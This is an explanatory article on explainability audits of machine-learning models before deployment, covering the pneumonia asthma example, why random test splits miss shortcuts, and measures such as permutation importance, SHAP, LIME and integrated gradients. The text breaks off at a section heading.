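# Explainability audits before a model is deployed: which variables it relies on, how stable that reliance is, and what the tests miss

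## What an explainability audit is and why test accuracy is not enough

An explainability audit checks, before a trained machine-learning model is deployed, which variables its predictions depend on and whether they should. It accompanies the usual accuracy test, which measures how often the model is right about new cases. That test is useful, but it doesn't show why the model is right, and a model can be right for reasons that hold in old records but not where it will be used.

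An American project on pneumonia ran into this problem in the mid-1990s. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the project and reanalyzed its data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The project's researchers wanted to estimate each patient's chance of dying so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and for low-risk patients it is also safer, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

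A model here is a formula or program that takes a fixed list of facts about a case, called variables, and returns a prediction. The variables might include a patient's age and whether the patient has asthma. The label is what the model predicts, such as whether the patient died in hospital. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the labels of a large set of past cases, the training data. A flexible enough model can fit those cases by memorising them, so researchers keep some other cases back, the held-out test data, and measure accuracy only on those.

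Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adult inpatients from 78 hospitals in 23 states in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of the patients had died. Clinical experts picked 46 variables, and the team randomly assigned 9,847 patients to the training data and 4,352 to the test data. They built eight kinds of model. One was logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results. Another was a neural network with roughly 600 weights, which nobody could interpret by reading them. A third learned if-then rules that people could read. In 1995 Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, gave a typical rule, which predicts high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60.

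### The asthma rule

On one of the project's data sets, the rule learner produced an unexpected rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would be dangerous, because asthma patients are at much higher risk without that care.

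The project decided not to try its neural networks on patients and went ahead with logistic regression, because the networks might have learned harmful patterns that nobody knew to look for. Nobody had seen even the asthma pattern in a neural network. The researchers inferred that it was there because a simpler method had found it in the same kind of data. Caruana and colleagues list several ways to repair a network for a known fault like this, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but other faults could remain unknown. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, and the network would recommend sending them home too. The logistic regression had learned the same thing about asthma, but a person could find the weight and change it.

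The project gave up rather little accuracy through this caution. Accuracy here means AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the 14,199 patients, the neural network's advantage over logistic regression was only about 0.02, and the 1997 study found the error rates of all eight models within one percentage point of each other. Caruana and colleagues quote a larger gap, 0.86 for the neural network against 0.77 for logistic regression, but those figures match a different and smaller data set. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) describes that data set, which had 2,287 patients, 686 of them in the test data, and a label that covered severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as death.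 Even there the gap looks partly accidental, since logistic regression scored 0.828 with 1,200 training cases and dropped to 0.774 with 1,601, possibly because of the way it selected variables.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the same 14,199 patients, with the same split. It is a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which computes a risk score

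$$s = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

and turns it into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Here $\beta_0$ is a constant, each $f_j$ is a curve for one variable, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of variables. The pneumonia model had 56 such terms, and a doctor can look at every one. It reached an AUC of 0.8576, against 0.8432 for logistic regression and 0.8460 and 0.8493 for two less readable methods built from many decision trees. On this problem, at least, readability cost nothing.

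The asthma term again lowered risk when Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same records in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. Asthma cut the predicted odds of death by 20%. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%, the odds fall from 0.111 to 0.089 and the predicted risk falls to about 8.2%. If a hospital admitted only patients with a predicted risk above 9%, it would send this patient home because of the asthma term. They also found that the effect hardly depends on the type of model or algorithm. This makes the earlier inference about the neural network more believable, although it isn't direct evidence of what that network learned.

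Reading the terms revealed patterns the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably because those patients too get care early. Lengerich and colleagues put the reductions in odds at 18% and over 30%. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape because 91% of patients' heart rates were recorded as zero, which the database used both for "normal" and for "not measured".

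An editor can delete or redraw a bad term. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) shows an edit that gives asthma patients average risk and describes it as conservative, since their risk arguably should be above average. But the model shows only the pattern. Somebody had to know how hospitals treat asthma to recognize that the pattern came from intensive care.

### Why a random test set shares the flaw

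All these models had passed the ordinary check, and an invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of them with asthma. Thanks to intensive care, only 60 of the asthma patients died (6%), compared with 1,080 of the other 9,000 (12%). A random 70:30 split puts about 700 asthma patients in the training data, with about 42 deaths, and about 300 in the test data, with about 18. The model learns to predict a 6% death rate for asthma patients, which matches the test data. If the hospital then starts sending these patients home and 20% of them die, the model will predict 60 deaths among the next 1,000, but there will be 200. The test data could not have revealed this error because every asthma patient in the records had been treated.

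Let $P$ be the process that produced the records, including who came to hospital, how doctors treated them and who died. A random split makes the training data and the test data two samples from $P$, so the average test error is a fair estimate of $E_P[\ell(f(x), y)]$, the error to expect from model $f$ on further cases from $P$. Here $\ell$ measures how far a prediction $f(x)$ is from the label $y$. But the hospital needs to know the error under a different process, $Q$, in which doctors act on the predictions. A random test set can expose memorising, because a memorised case does not help with a new one. If the model relies on a pattern that holds in $P$ but not in $Q$, however, the test will not reveal the problem. Adding more patients from $P$ gives a more precise estimate of the error under $P$, which may still differ from the error under $Q$.

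In their 1997 pneumonia study, Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They could not test this because every patient in their data was an inpatient. They called high accuracy necessary but insufficient for a useful decision aid. They also explained that the ideal data will probably never exist, because collecting it would mean sending seriously ill people home at random. The smaller data set did include outpatients, but doctors had chosen whom to treat at home, so the asthma patients in that group had presumably looked well enough to go.

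Sometimes a better test set does exist, and results on it can be very different. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) reports an experiment on a benchmark for diagnosing pneumonia in children. The researchers trained a classifier only on properties of the image files, without access to the pictures. They first used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the training pool into five random parts and tests on each part a model trained on the other four. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on sick and on healthy children, was 0.992. On the benchmark's separate official test set it was 0.496, which is no better than chance. Files from sick and healthy children in the training pool had evidently been stored or processed differently. Anyone who pooled all the images and split them again at random could have carried that difference into both the training and test sets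 and reported a near-perfect diagnosis.

Researchers call this a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to involuntary movements of the person asking the question.

The same problem occurs outside medicine. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection in three languages, found models that relied on text length. It notes that the usual 80:20 split cannot reveal this because the shortcut is equally present in both parts. For fake-news data, *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) recommends the simple precaution of training a model on the metadata alone and suspecting the benchmark if that model does well. This test shows that a shortcut is available, but finding out whether a particular model uses it requires examining that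 model.

### The four questions

Caruana (2017) asked an audience whether a model would be safe to use if it were built from data on a million patients, with thousands of good variables, and had a test AUC of 0.95. His answer was no, because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit it. This calls for a readable model, which is a strict requirement because many models in use are neural networks that nobody can read term by term. An explainability audit tries to get the information a readable model would provide by examining the model from outside, and it has four questions to answer.

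1. Which variables does this model use? The auditor changes inputs and records what happens to the output, or applies a feature attribution method, which gives each variable a score for its part in a prediction.
2. Is the answer repeatable? A second run of the explanation method, or a second model trained on the same task, may give a different list.
3. Do those variables predict in other environments? An environment is a setting with its own data, such as one hospital, one region or one year.
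4. Should the model use them? This depends on what the model is for, and no calculation on the training data can settle it.

A good answer to one of these questions is not evidence of a good answer to the next, as the asthma example shows. The readable models plainly used asthma, and the finding was repeatable, since rule learning, logistic regression and the additive model all produced it. Asthma would even have predicted well in a new hospital, provided that hospital also rushed asthma patients into intensive care. It would have failed among patients at home, which is the environment that mattered. The fourth answer depends on what the model is used for. The asthma term is fine for a hospital that wants to forecast deaths among its inpatients under existing care, but not for deciding who gets a bed.

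An audit should therefore report several scores rather than a single grade. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) audits explanations of models that detect attacks on computer networks. It keeps six scores separate, including how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour, whether repeated runs agree and whether different methods agree. The methods often disagreed. On one neural network, two common attribution methods ranked the variables so differently that the correlation between the rankings was −0.137. An auditor with only one of those rankings would not have known how little to trust it.

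### Who carries out an audit, and when

In the pneumonia project, the developers examined their own models after measuring test accuracy and before a planned clinical trial. This is the natural time for an audit, because the model has to be finished, since further training can change which variables it uses, and no patient should depend on it yet. A trial measures something different. The one that Cooper and colleagues proposed in 1997 would have given the decision aid to some doctors at random and compared how their patients and other doctors' patients fared.

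The builders can work with others, and probably should on the fourth question. An engineer can discover that asthma lowers a risk score, but explaining why takes someone who works on the wards. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* describes a team of engineers, clinicians and quantitative scientists who built a model to predict, at admission, whether a patient would die in hospital. They checked its performance on past records, then on data from other hospitals, and then on new patients once it was running inside the electronic health record. An outside auditor or a regulator can ask the same four questions if they have access to the model and suitable data.

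That team had agreed to use the model to start conversations about goals of care and palliative care early with patients at high risk. Then, in a discussion of workflow, someone asked whether it could also be used to triage patients. The model had done well in all three rounds of testing, but triage decides who gets which care, and the model had learned from patients who had already received care. Its predictions are therefore open to the same objection as the asthma rule.

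## What it means for a model to rely on a variable

A model's reliance on a variable is how much its output or error changes when an auditor changes that variable without changing the model. Reliance describes one finished model, and people easily confuse it with facts about the world or the data.

The pneumonia models relied on asthma, although asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) repeats an older example of mistaking reliance for causation. A model that predicts scurvy in sailors from how much citrus they consume would rely on citrus, and someone might conclude that citrus prevents scurvy. But boiled citrus juice did not prevent it, because boiling degrades vitamin C, the protective substance. Learning this would change what a ship's doctor should do, but not the model's reliance on citrus.

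Correlation with the label is a property of the data, not of the model. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term marginal importance for how much a variable, used alone, improves predictions over always predicting the same number. A variable can have high marginal importance only because it is correlated with another variable that carries the signal, and a model may ignore it completely.

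### Measuring reliance by shuffling

The usual test is permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, models that average the predictions of many decision trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned it into a definition for any model. Let $x_j$ be the variable of interest, $x_{-j}$ all the others, and $x'_j$ the value of the same variable in another case drawn at random. Then

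$$e_{\text{orig}} = E[\ell(f(x_j, x_{-j}), y)], \qquad e_{\text{switch}} = E[\ell(f(x'_j, x_{-j}), y)], \qquad MR = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}}{e_{\text{orig}}}$$

Model reliance, $MR$, is the error after switching divided by the error before. A value of 2 means the error doubles, and 1 means no reliance. The value can fall below 1 if the model has learned a relationship with the wrong sign, so that its error is lower with a random value than with the real one. Many auditors use the difference $e_{\text{switch}} - e_{\text{orig}}$ instead of the ratio.

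In practice the auditor works through these steps:

1. Compute the model's average error on a set of labelled cases, preferably held-out ones.
2. Shuffle the column for one variable, so that cases swap values, and leave the other columns, the labels and the model alone.
3. Compute the error again and compare.
4. Repeat with fresh shuffles, average the results, restore the column and go on to the next variable.

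Suppose $x$ is 1, 1, −1 and −1 in four cases, the label is $2x$, and the model predicts $2x$ without error. If shuffling $x$ gives −1, 1, 1, −1, the first and third predictions are wrong by 4, so the mean squared error is $(16+0+16+0)/4 = 8$. Another shuffle could leave the column unchanged and give 0, or reverse every sign and give 16. The average over all six possible arrangements is 8. Because the error depends on the shuffle, teaching slides from LMU Munich recommend averaging over repeated shuffles, and Fisher and colleagues go further by switching values between all pairs of cases.

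According to the slides, the score also includes interactions, meaning effects that a variable has only in combination with others. Suppose a random half of patients get a drug that raises blood pressure by 10 points in one recognisable half of the population and lowers it by 10 in the other. The average effect is zero, but shuffling gives the model the wrong treatment status half the time. Each such mistake puts its prediction off by 10, so the mean squared error rises by 50. Fisher and colleagues derived a general formula in which reliance on the treatment depends on the size of its average effect and on how much the effect varies between patients. This holds if the model predicts the true average outcome for every kind of patient and treatment is as good as random among similar patients. Without those conditions, the score has no causal meaning.

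A low score may also mean only that the model is poor. *Permutation feature importance*, a manual page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, explains that a variable of little importance to a poor model could be highly predictive in a better one. The auditor should therefore check held-out accuracy first.

### Three models that predict identically

A small example shows how most of these ideas differ. The outcome is $y = 2x_1 + \text{noise}$. A second variable, $x_2$, is an exact copy of $x_1$, perhaps because the same measurement reaches the model through two databases. Both variables have mean 0 and variance 1. Model A predicts $2x_1$, model B predicts $x_1 + x_2$, and model C predicts $2x_2$. All three give the same prediction on every case in the data, so no accuracy test on that data can distinguish them.

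| Rise in mean squared error | Model A: $2x_1$ | Model B: $x_1 + x_2$ | Model C: $2x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle $x_1$ | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Shuffle $x_2$ | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Shuffle both together | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Drop either one and retrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The source of $x_2$ fails and reads zero | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The first two rows follow from a formula for linear models that Fisher and colleagues proved and that Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, extended. If the prediction is the weighted sum $\sum_k \beta_k x_k$, shuffling $x_j$ raises the squared error by

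$$2\beta_j\Big[\mathrm{Cov}(y, x_j) - \sum_{k \neq j} \beta_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_k, x_j)\Big]$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}(y, x_1) = 2$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, x_2) = 1$. The formula gives $2 \cdot 2 \cdot (2 - 0) = 8$ for model A, $2 \cdot 1 \cdot (2 - 1) = 2$ for model B, and zero for model C, because its weight on $x_1$ is zero. These figures would depend on the noise variance if they were expressed as ratios. The reliance of models A, B and C on $x_1$ would then be 9, 3 and 1 with a noise variance of 1, and 3, 1.5 and 1 with a noise variance of 4.

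Testing correlated variables one at a time can understate how much a model relies on them. Model B's only information comes from two copies of the same variable. Each copy scores 2, for a total of 4, but shuffling both columns in the same order, so that the copies still match, raises the error by 8. The sum of the single scores can also be too high. In the blood-pressure example, shuffling the variable that separates the two halves of the population raises the error by 100, shuffling the treatment raises it by 50, and shuffling both together raises it by 100. An auditor can't work out the joint score from the single scores, and so has to shuffle correlated variables as a group.

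The last row of the table shows what happens if the second database breaks down after deployment and sends zeros. Model A is unaffected, while model C loses all its predictive power. Their equal accuracy concealed this difference in risk. Shuffling ranks the models correctly, but it doesn't predict how much the error will rise, which depends on how the source fails. If the variable averaged 10 instead of 0, a reading of zero would raise model C's error by 404, but the shuffling score would still be 8.

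Many more models fit these data equally well. For example, the model $10x_1 - 8x_2$ makes the same predictions as A, B and C, yet shuffling $x_1$ raises its error by 200, and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it by 64. Reliance on a variable can therefore vary greatly among equally accurate models, and Fisher and colleagues, and Dong and Rudin, developed ways to map that range.

### Using a variable and needing it

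Model A uses only $x_1$, but dropping $x_1$ and retraining doesn't increase the error, because the new model can use $x_2$. Fisher and colleagues call the increase in error from retraining without a variable "algorithm reliance", since the two models being compared share only the algorithm that trained them. Algorithm reliance doesn't measure how much either model relies on the variable.

*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) uses the terms predictive sensitivity and model necessity for this distinction, and derives how far the two diverge in linear regression. Here $\Delta$ measures how closely the variables are related, from 0 (unrelated) to nearly 1 (almost copies of each other). On a square-root scale, the shuffling score is $\beta\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)}$ and the retraining score is approximately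 $\beta(1-\Delta)$. With three variables of weight 1 and $\Delta = 0$, the full formulas give a rise in squared error of 2 after shuffling and 1 after retraining. At $\Delta = 0.9$, the rise after shuffling is 5.24, because the variables' variance is also higher, and the rise after retraining is only 0.015. In simulations, linear models matched the formulas closely, and random forests followed the same pattern less exactly.

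The same divergence can occur with real data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 variables. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its values and kept the trained model, but low when they shuffled its values and trained a new one. The data set also contains a "feels like" temperature, which the new model can presumably use instead.

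Which test to run depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to stop paying for a blood test should retrain the model without the result and check whether it predicts as well. If the hospital worries that the laboratory sometimes mixes up samples, it should disturb the result in the current model's input to check whether that model relies on it. Retraining also takes more computation, since each variable tested requires a new model.

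Correlated variables should be grouped in this test too. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such tests, includes a "leave-one-group-out" method that drops several variables at once. In the copied example, dropping either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone and retraining did not raise the error, but dropping both raises it by 4. That is half the increase of 8 from joint shuffling, because a retrained model with no useful information predicts the average, whereas the shuffled model still makes predictions that are often far from the average, based on the wrong values. An auditor should therefore not compare scores from the two tests as if they were on the same scale.

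### Proxies

A proxy is a variable that carries information about another variable that the model does not receive or should not use. The other variable is often a protected attribute, such as race or sex, that a decision must not depend on. Deleting the attribute and retraining can leave its information available to the model through a proxy, as the copied variable shows. If $x_1$ is the protected attribute, deleting it from model A's data and retraining produces model C, which gives every person the same prediction as before. Deletion also makes the audit harder, because auditors no longer have the attribute's column to shuffle.

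Most proxies are imperfect, but they can still preserve much of the dependence. Suppose a lender approved 80% of applicants in one group and 50% in another of equal size, purely because of their group. Suppose also that there are two districts, and 90% of each group live in their own. A model trained on these decisions, with district but not group as an input, will predict an approval rate of 77% in one district and 53% in the other. The average prediction is 74.6% for the first group and 55.4% for the second. Deleting the attribute has reduced the gap from 30 points to about 19, and further proxies could bring it back towards 30.

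A hiring model that reads applicants' names could pick up information about their ethnicity without receiving a column for it. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) analyzed two models trained on a data set of about 13 million American voters' names, which researchers use to classify ethnicity.

To look for proxies, an auditor can train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the remaining variables. If it succeeds, the auditor can shuffle the predictive variables as a group to see whether the audited model relies on them. A high importance score does not prove that the model uses them as proxies, because shuffling also destroys any other information they carry. Income, for example, may differ between groups and also indicate whether someone can repay a loan.

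Fisher and colleagues tried to estimate how much COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, depends on race and sex. They could not inspect the COMPAS model, so they trained models to predict its scores from public criminal records in Broward County, Florida, and included race and sex among the variables. If COMPAS uses a proxy for race that the public records lack, race can stand in for it in these models, so their reliance on race also covers unseen proxies. Fisher and colleagues concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This assumes that at least one of their accurate models relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does. Even if the conclusion is right, these factors could still matter a good deal.

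### The objection that shuffling creates impossible cases

Hooker and Mentch object to any shuffling when variables depend on each other. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men. Some variables are calculated directly from others. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) mentions a density that astronomers calculate from the size, width and length of a recorded flash of light. Shuffling only the width produces flashes whose density doesn't match their size, width and length.

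The model has to extrapolate to such cases because it had no training data there, and its predictions may be arbitrary. Hooker and Mentch demonstrated this with simulated data whose true formula they knew. Ten variables affected the outcome, five of them with a weight of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Linear models ranked all ten correctly. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three variables of equal weight, and often above one with a weight of 1.2. In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended only on $x_1$, but forests still gave some importance to $x_2$, which was correlated with it. Where the data contained no cases with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, individual trees used predictions from the nearest region that had data, and in some trees the choice of region depended on $x_2$.

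The usual response is to shuffle a variable in a way that accounts for the others. Fisher and colleagues also defined a conditional version of model reliance, which switches a variable's values only between cases that match on all the other variables. This measures reliance on the information that the variable alone provides. In their example, a model predicts promotion from age and wealth, and switching wealth only among people of the same age shows how much the model relies on what wealth adds to age. Exact matches are rare when there are many variables, so the auditor can instead predict the variable from the others, shuffle only the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted values), and add them back to the predictions. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) notes that this takes one extra regression for each variable.

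Borgonovo and colleagues, including Rudin, who co-wrote the original definition, now call unrestricted shuffling flawed. They found that even shuffled residuals can land outside the range of the data, and they avoid this by first converting each variable to a bell-shaped scale according to its ranks. They trained a linear model with interactions on a standard set of Boston house prices, in which the variance of the price is about 84. Ordinary shuffling gave a zoning variable a score of about 220, the highest of any variable, while their method gave it 0.72. A second restricted method in the same study gave it 54, so the choice of remedy also matters. The random forest's scores on these data hardly changed.

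Conditional scores can hide a model's reliance on correlated variables. In the copied example, all cases with the same $x_2$ also have the same $x_1$, so switching between them changes nothing. All three models therefore score zero on both variables, and the test cannot distinguish model A from model C. Zhu and Apley show that scores shrink gradually as the correlation strengthens. In a linear model with two correlated variables, the conditional score of a variable with weight $\beta$ and variance 1 is proportional to $\beta^2(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At $\rho = 0.9$, only 19% of $\beta^2$ remains, so an unrelated variable with half the weight would rank higher, at 25%. They consider this as bad as extrapolation, especially if the correlation might not hold later.

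Zhu and Apley propose moving each variable in small steps from values that occur in the data and adding up the changes in the prediction. For a linear model, this is designed to recover the variance that each variable contributes, which for $x_1$ would be 4 in model A, 1 in model B and 0 in model C. Borgonovo and colleagues tested two other scores built from small steps. One score ranked a correlated pair of variables as if they were uncorrelated, which Borgonovo and colleagues considered a flaw because they used the conditional score as the correct answer. Zhu and Apley want a score to behave this way, so the two teams disagree about what to measure, and simulations cannot resolve that disagreement.

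For an audit before deployment, the answer probably depends on whether the strange combinations could ever reach the model. Pregnant men will appear in a hospital's records only by mistake, so a high score that comes only from them matters little. But two databases that have always agreed may well stop agreeing, so cases where they disagree are worth testing. Borgonovo and colleagues also compare a model's predictions before and after shuffling, which any auditor can do. In the Boston model, ordinary shuffling of the zoning variable produced a long tail of extreme predictions that largely disappeared under restricted shuffling.

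## How attribution methods score variables

Permutation importance gives each variable one score for the whole model. But a doctor or a rejected loan applicant usually wants an explanation of one prediction, which most feature attribution methods produce first. Many of them compare the model's output for one case with its output for a reference, called the baseline, and divide the difference among the variables. An auditor can then combine the explanations of many cases to rank the variables. When variables are correlated, the choice of baseline can determine which of them the difference is attributed to.

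### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Štrumbelj and Kononenko first applied the idea to model predictions in 2010, according to the software paper *shapr* (2025). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) developed it into SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

The players are the model's $M$ variables. Let $v(S)$ be the output to expect from the model when only the variables in the set $S$ are known. With nothing known, this is the average prediction, and with everything known it is the prediction for the case at hand. To get from one to the other, reveal the variables one at a time and credit each with the change it brings. Since the order can matter, the Shapley value averages over all possible orders:

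$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all variables, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the variables in $S$ come before variable $j$.

In an example from Lundberg and Lee, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, compared with a baseline patient with neither, adding the fever first raises the score by 5, and then adding the cough lowers it by 3. In the other order, the cough raises the score by 5 and the fever lowers it by 3. Each symptom's average contribution is $(5-3)/2 = 1$, and the two contributions add up to the patient's score of 2. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit in this example and another, and the answers matched SHAP much better than they matched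 rival methods.

Shapley values also have a mathematical justification. The scores always add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. If a model changes so that a variable contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score cannot fall. Lundberg and Lee showed that, for a given $v$, Shapley values are the only way of dividing the credit that has both properties and gives nothing to missing inputs.

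The formula is expensive to compute. With 50 variables there are $2^{50}$ sets, about a quadrillion. One remedy is to sample some of the orders. Another, which Lundberg and Lee call Kernel SHAP, samples sets, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are estimates of the Shapley values. A set with $s$ known variables gets the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

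so the sets in which almost nothing or almost everything is known count most. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up correctly. Because of the sampling, two runs can give slightly different scores.

Shapley values can be computed with shortcuts for some models. In a linear model with independent variables, the Shapley value is $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, the weight times the variable's difference from its average. For models built from decision trees, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents an exact method that runs in polynomial time. The paper estimates that precise sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time on its kidney-disease data, and over three years to also score every pair of variables.

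### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the model near one case with a simple linear model that a person can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for any classifier. To explain a classifier's verdict on a document, it proceeds as follows:

1. Describe the document as a list of words, each present (1) or absent (0).
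2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting random words.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives.
4. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with at most $K$ words to these probabilities, and report its coefficients.

Images work the same way, except that the units are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which the method greys out. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

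$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros, $D$ is its distance from the original $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that rules out explanations with too many words. On a laptop, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds with 5,000 copies. An explanation of a large image network took about ten minutes.

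The width $\sigma$ determines what counts as near, and it can even change the sign of a score. Suppose LIME explains the patient with a fever and a cough, using each of the four combinations of symptoms once. If $\sigma$ is very large, all four count equally and each symptom gets a coefficient of +1. With $\sigma = 1$, and the squared distance equal to the number of symptoms removed, each gets about −0.85. As $\sigma$ shrinks further, the coefficients approach −3, because removing either symptom from this patient raises the score from 2 to 5. All of these numbers are valid. The negative ones describe small changes to this patient, while the Shapley value of +1 describes the patient's difference from someone with no symptoms.

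With the wide setting, the linear model's constant is 2, so it predicts a score of 4 for a patient whose actual score is 2. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are chosen by judgment and that its coefficients, unlike Shapley values, need not add up to the prediction. Kernel SHAP is in effect LIME with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable classifiers that used at most ten words for any one document, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered over 90% of those words. The researchers also noted two limits. If a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", greying out patches cannot reveal the rule, because the colour is in every patch. And if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no linear model will describe it well. An auditor can check for the second problem by measuring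 how well the linear model fits the altered copies.

### Gradients, integrated gradients and saliency maps

Neural networks allow a quicker approach. The gradient of the output with respect to a variable is the rate at which the output changes when that variable changes slightly, and the calculation that trains a network can also supply the gradients for every variable at once. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to make image saliency maps. Near a particular image $I_0$, the network's score for a class is approximately linear,

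$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\bigg|_{I_0}$$

and the size of each element of $w$ indicates how sensitive the score is to one colour value of one pixel. The map shows each pixel's largest value across the three colour channels. It takes a single backward pass through the network, and the bright areas often cover the object. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition, where their method had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner, which had been trained on the objects' locations as well as their names, had 29.9%.

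A gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to a variable, not how much the variable contributes to it. Model A from the copied-variable example, which predicts $2x_1$, has a gradient of 2 everywhere, even when $x_1$ is average and so contributes nothing to the difference from the average prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example of the opposite, a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1.

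Their solution, integrated gradients, collects the gradients along the whole straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the case $x$:

$$IG_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-variable network, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in output. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. A computer replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that with 20 to 300 steps the sum is usually within 5% of the integral. They advise checking that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ and using more steps if they do not. Shapley values would be much slower for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, since working through its 10,000 variables in even one order takes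 10,000 runs of the network.

The auditor still has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image, or a vector of zeros for each word of a text. But the formula multiplies by $x_j - x'_j$, so a black pixel compared with a black baseline always scores zero, even if the network depends on a dark patch. An image of random noise also contains no object, but using it as the baseline would give different scores.

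Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. Suppose the model is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is zero and the case is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the case. Shapley values give each variable one half because neither can raise the minimum until the other has also changed from zero. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". They also claimed that integrated gradients are the only method of their type with certain desirable properties. Later researchers found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved uniqueness from other sets of assumptions.

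### From single predictions to a ranking

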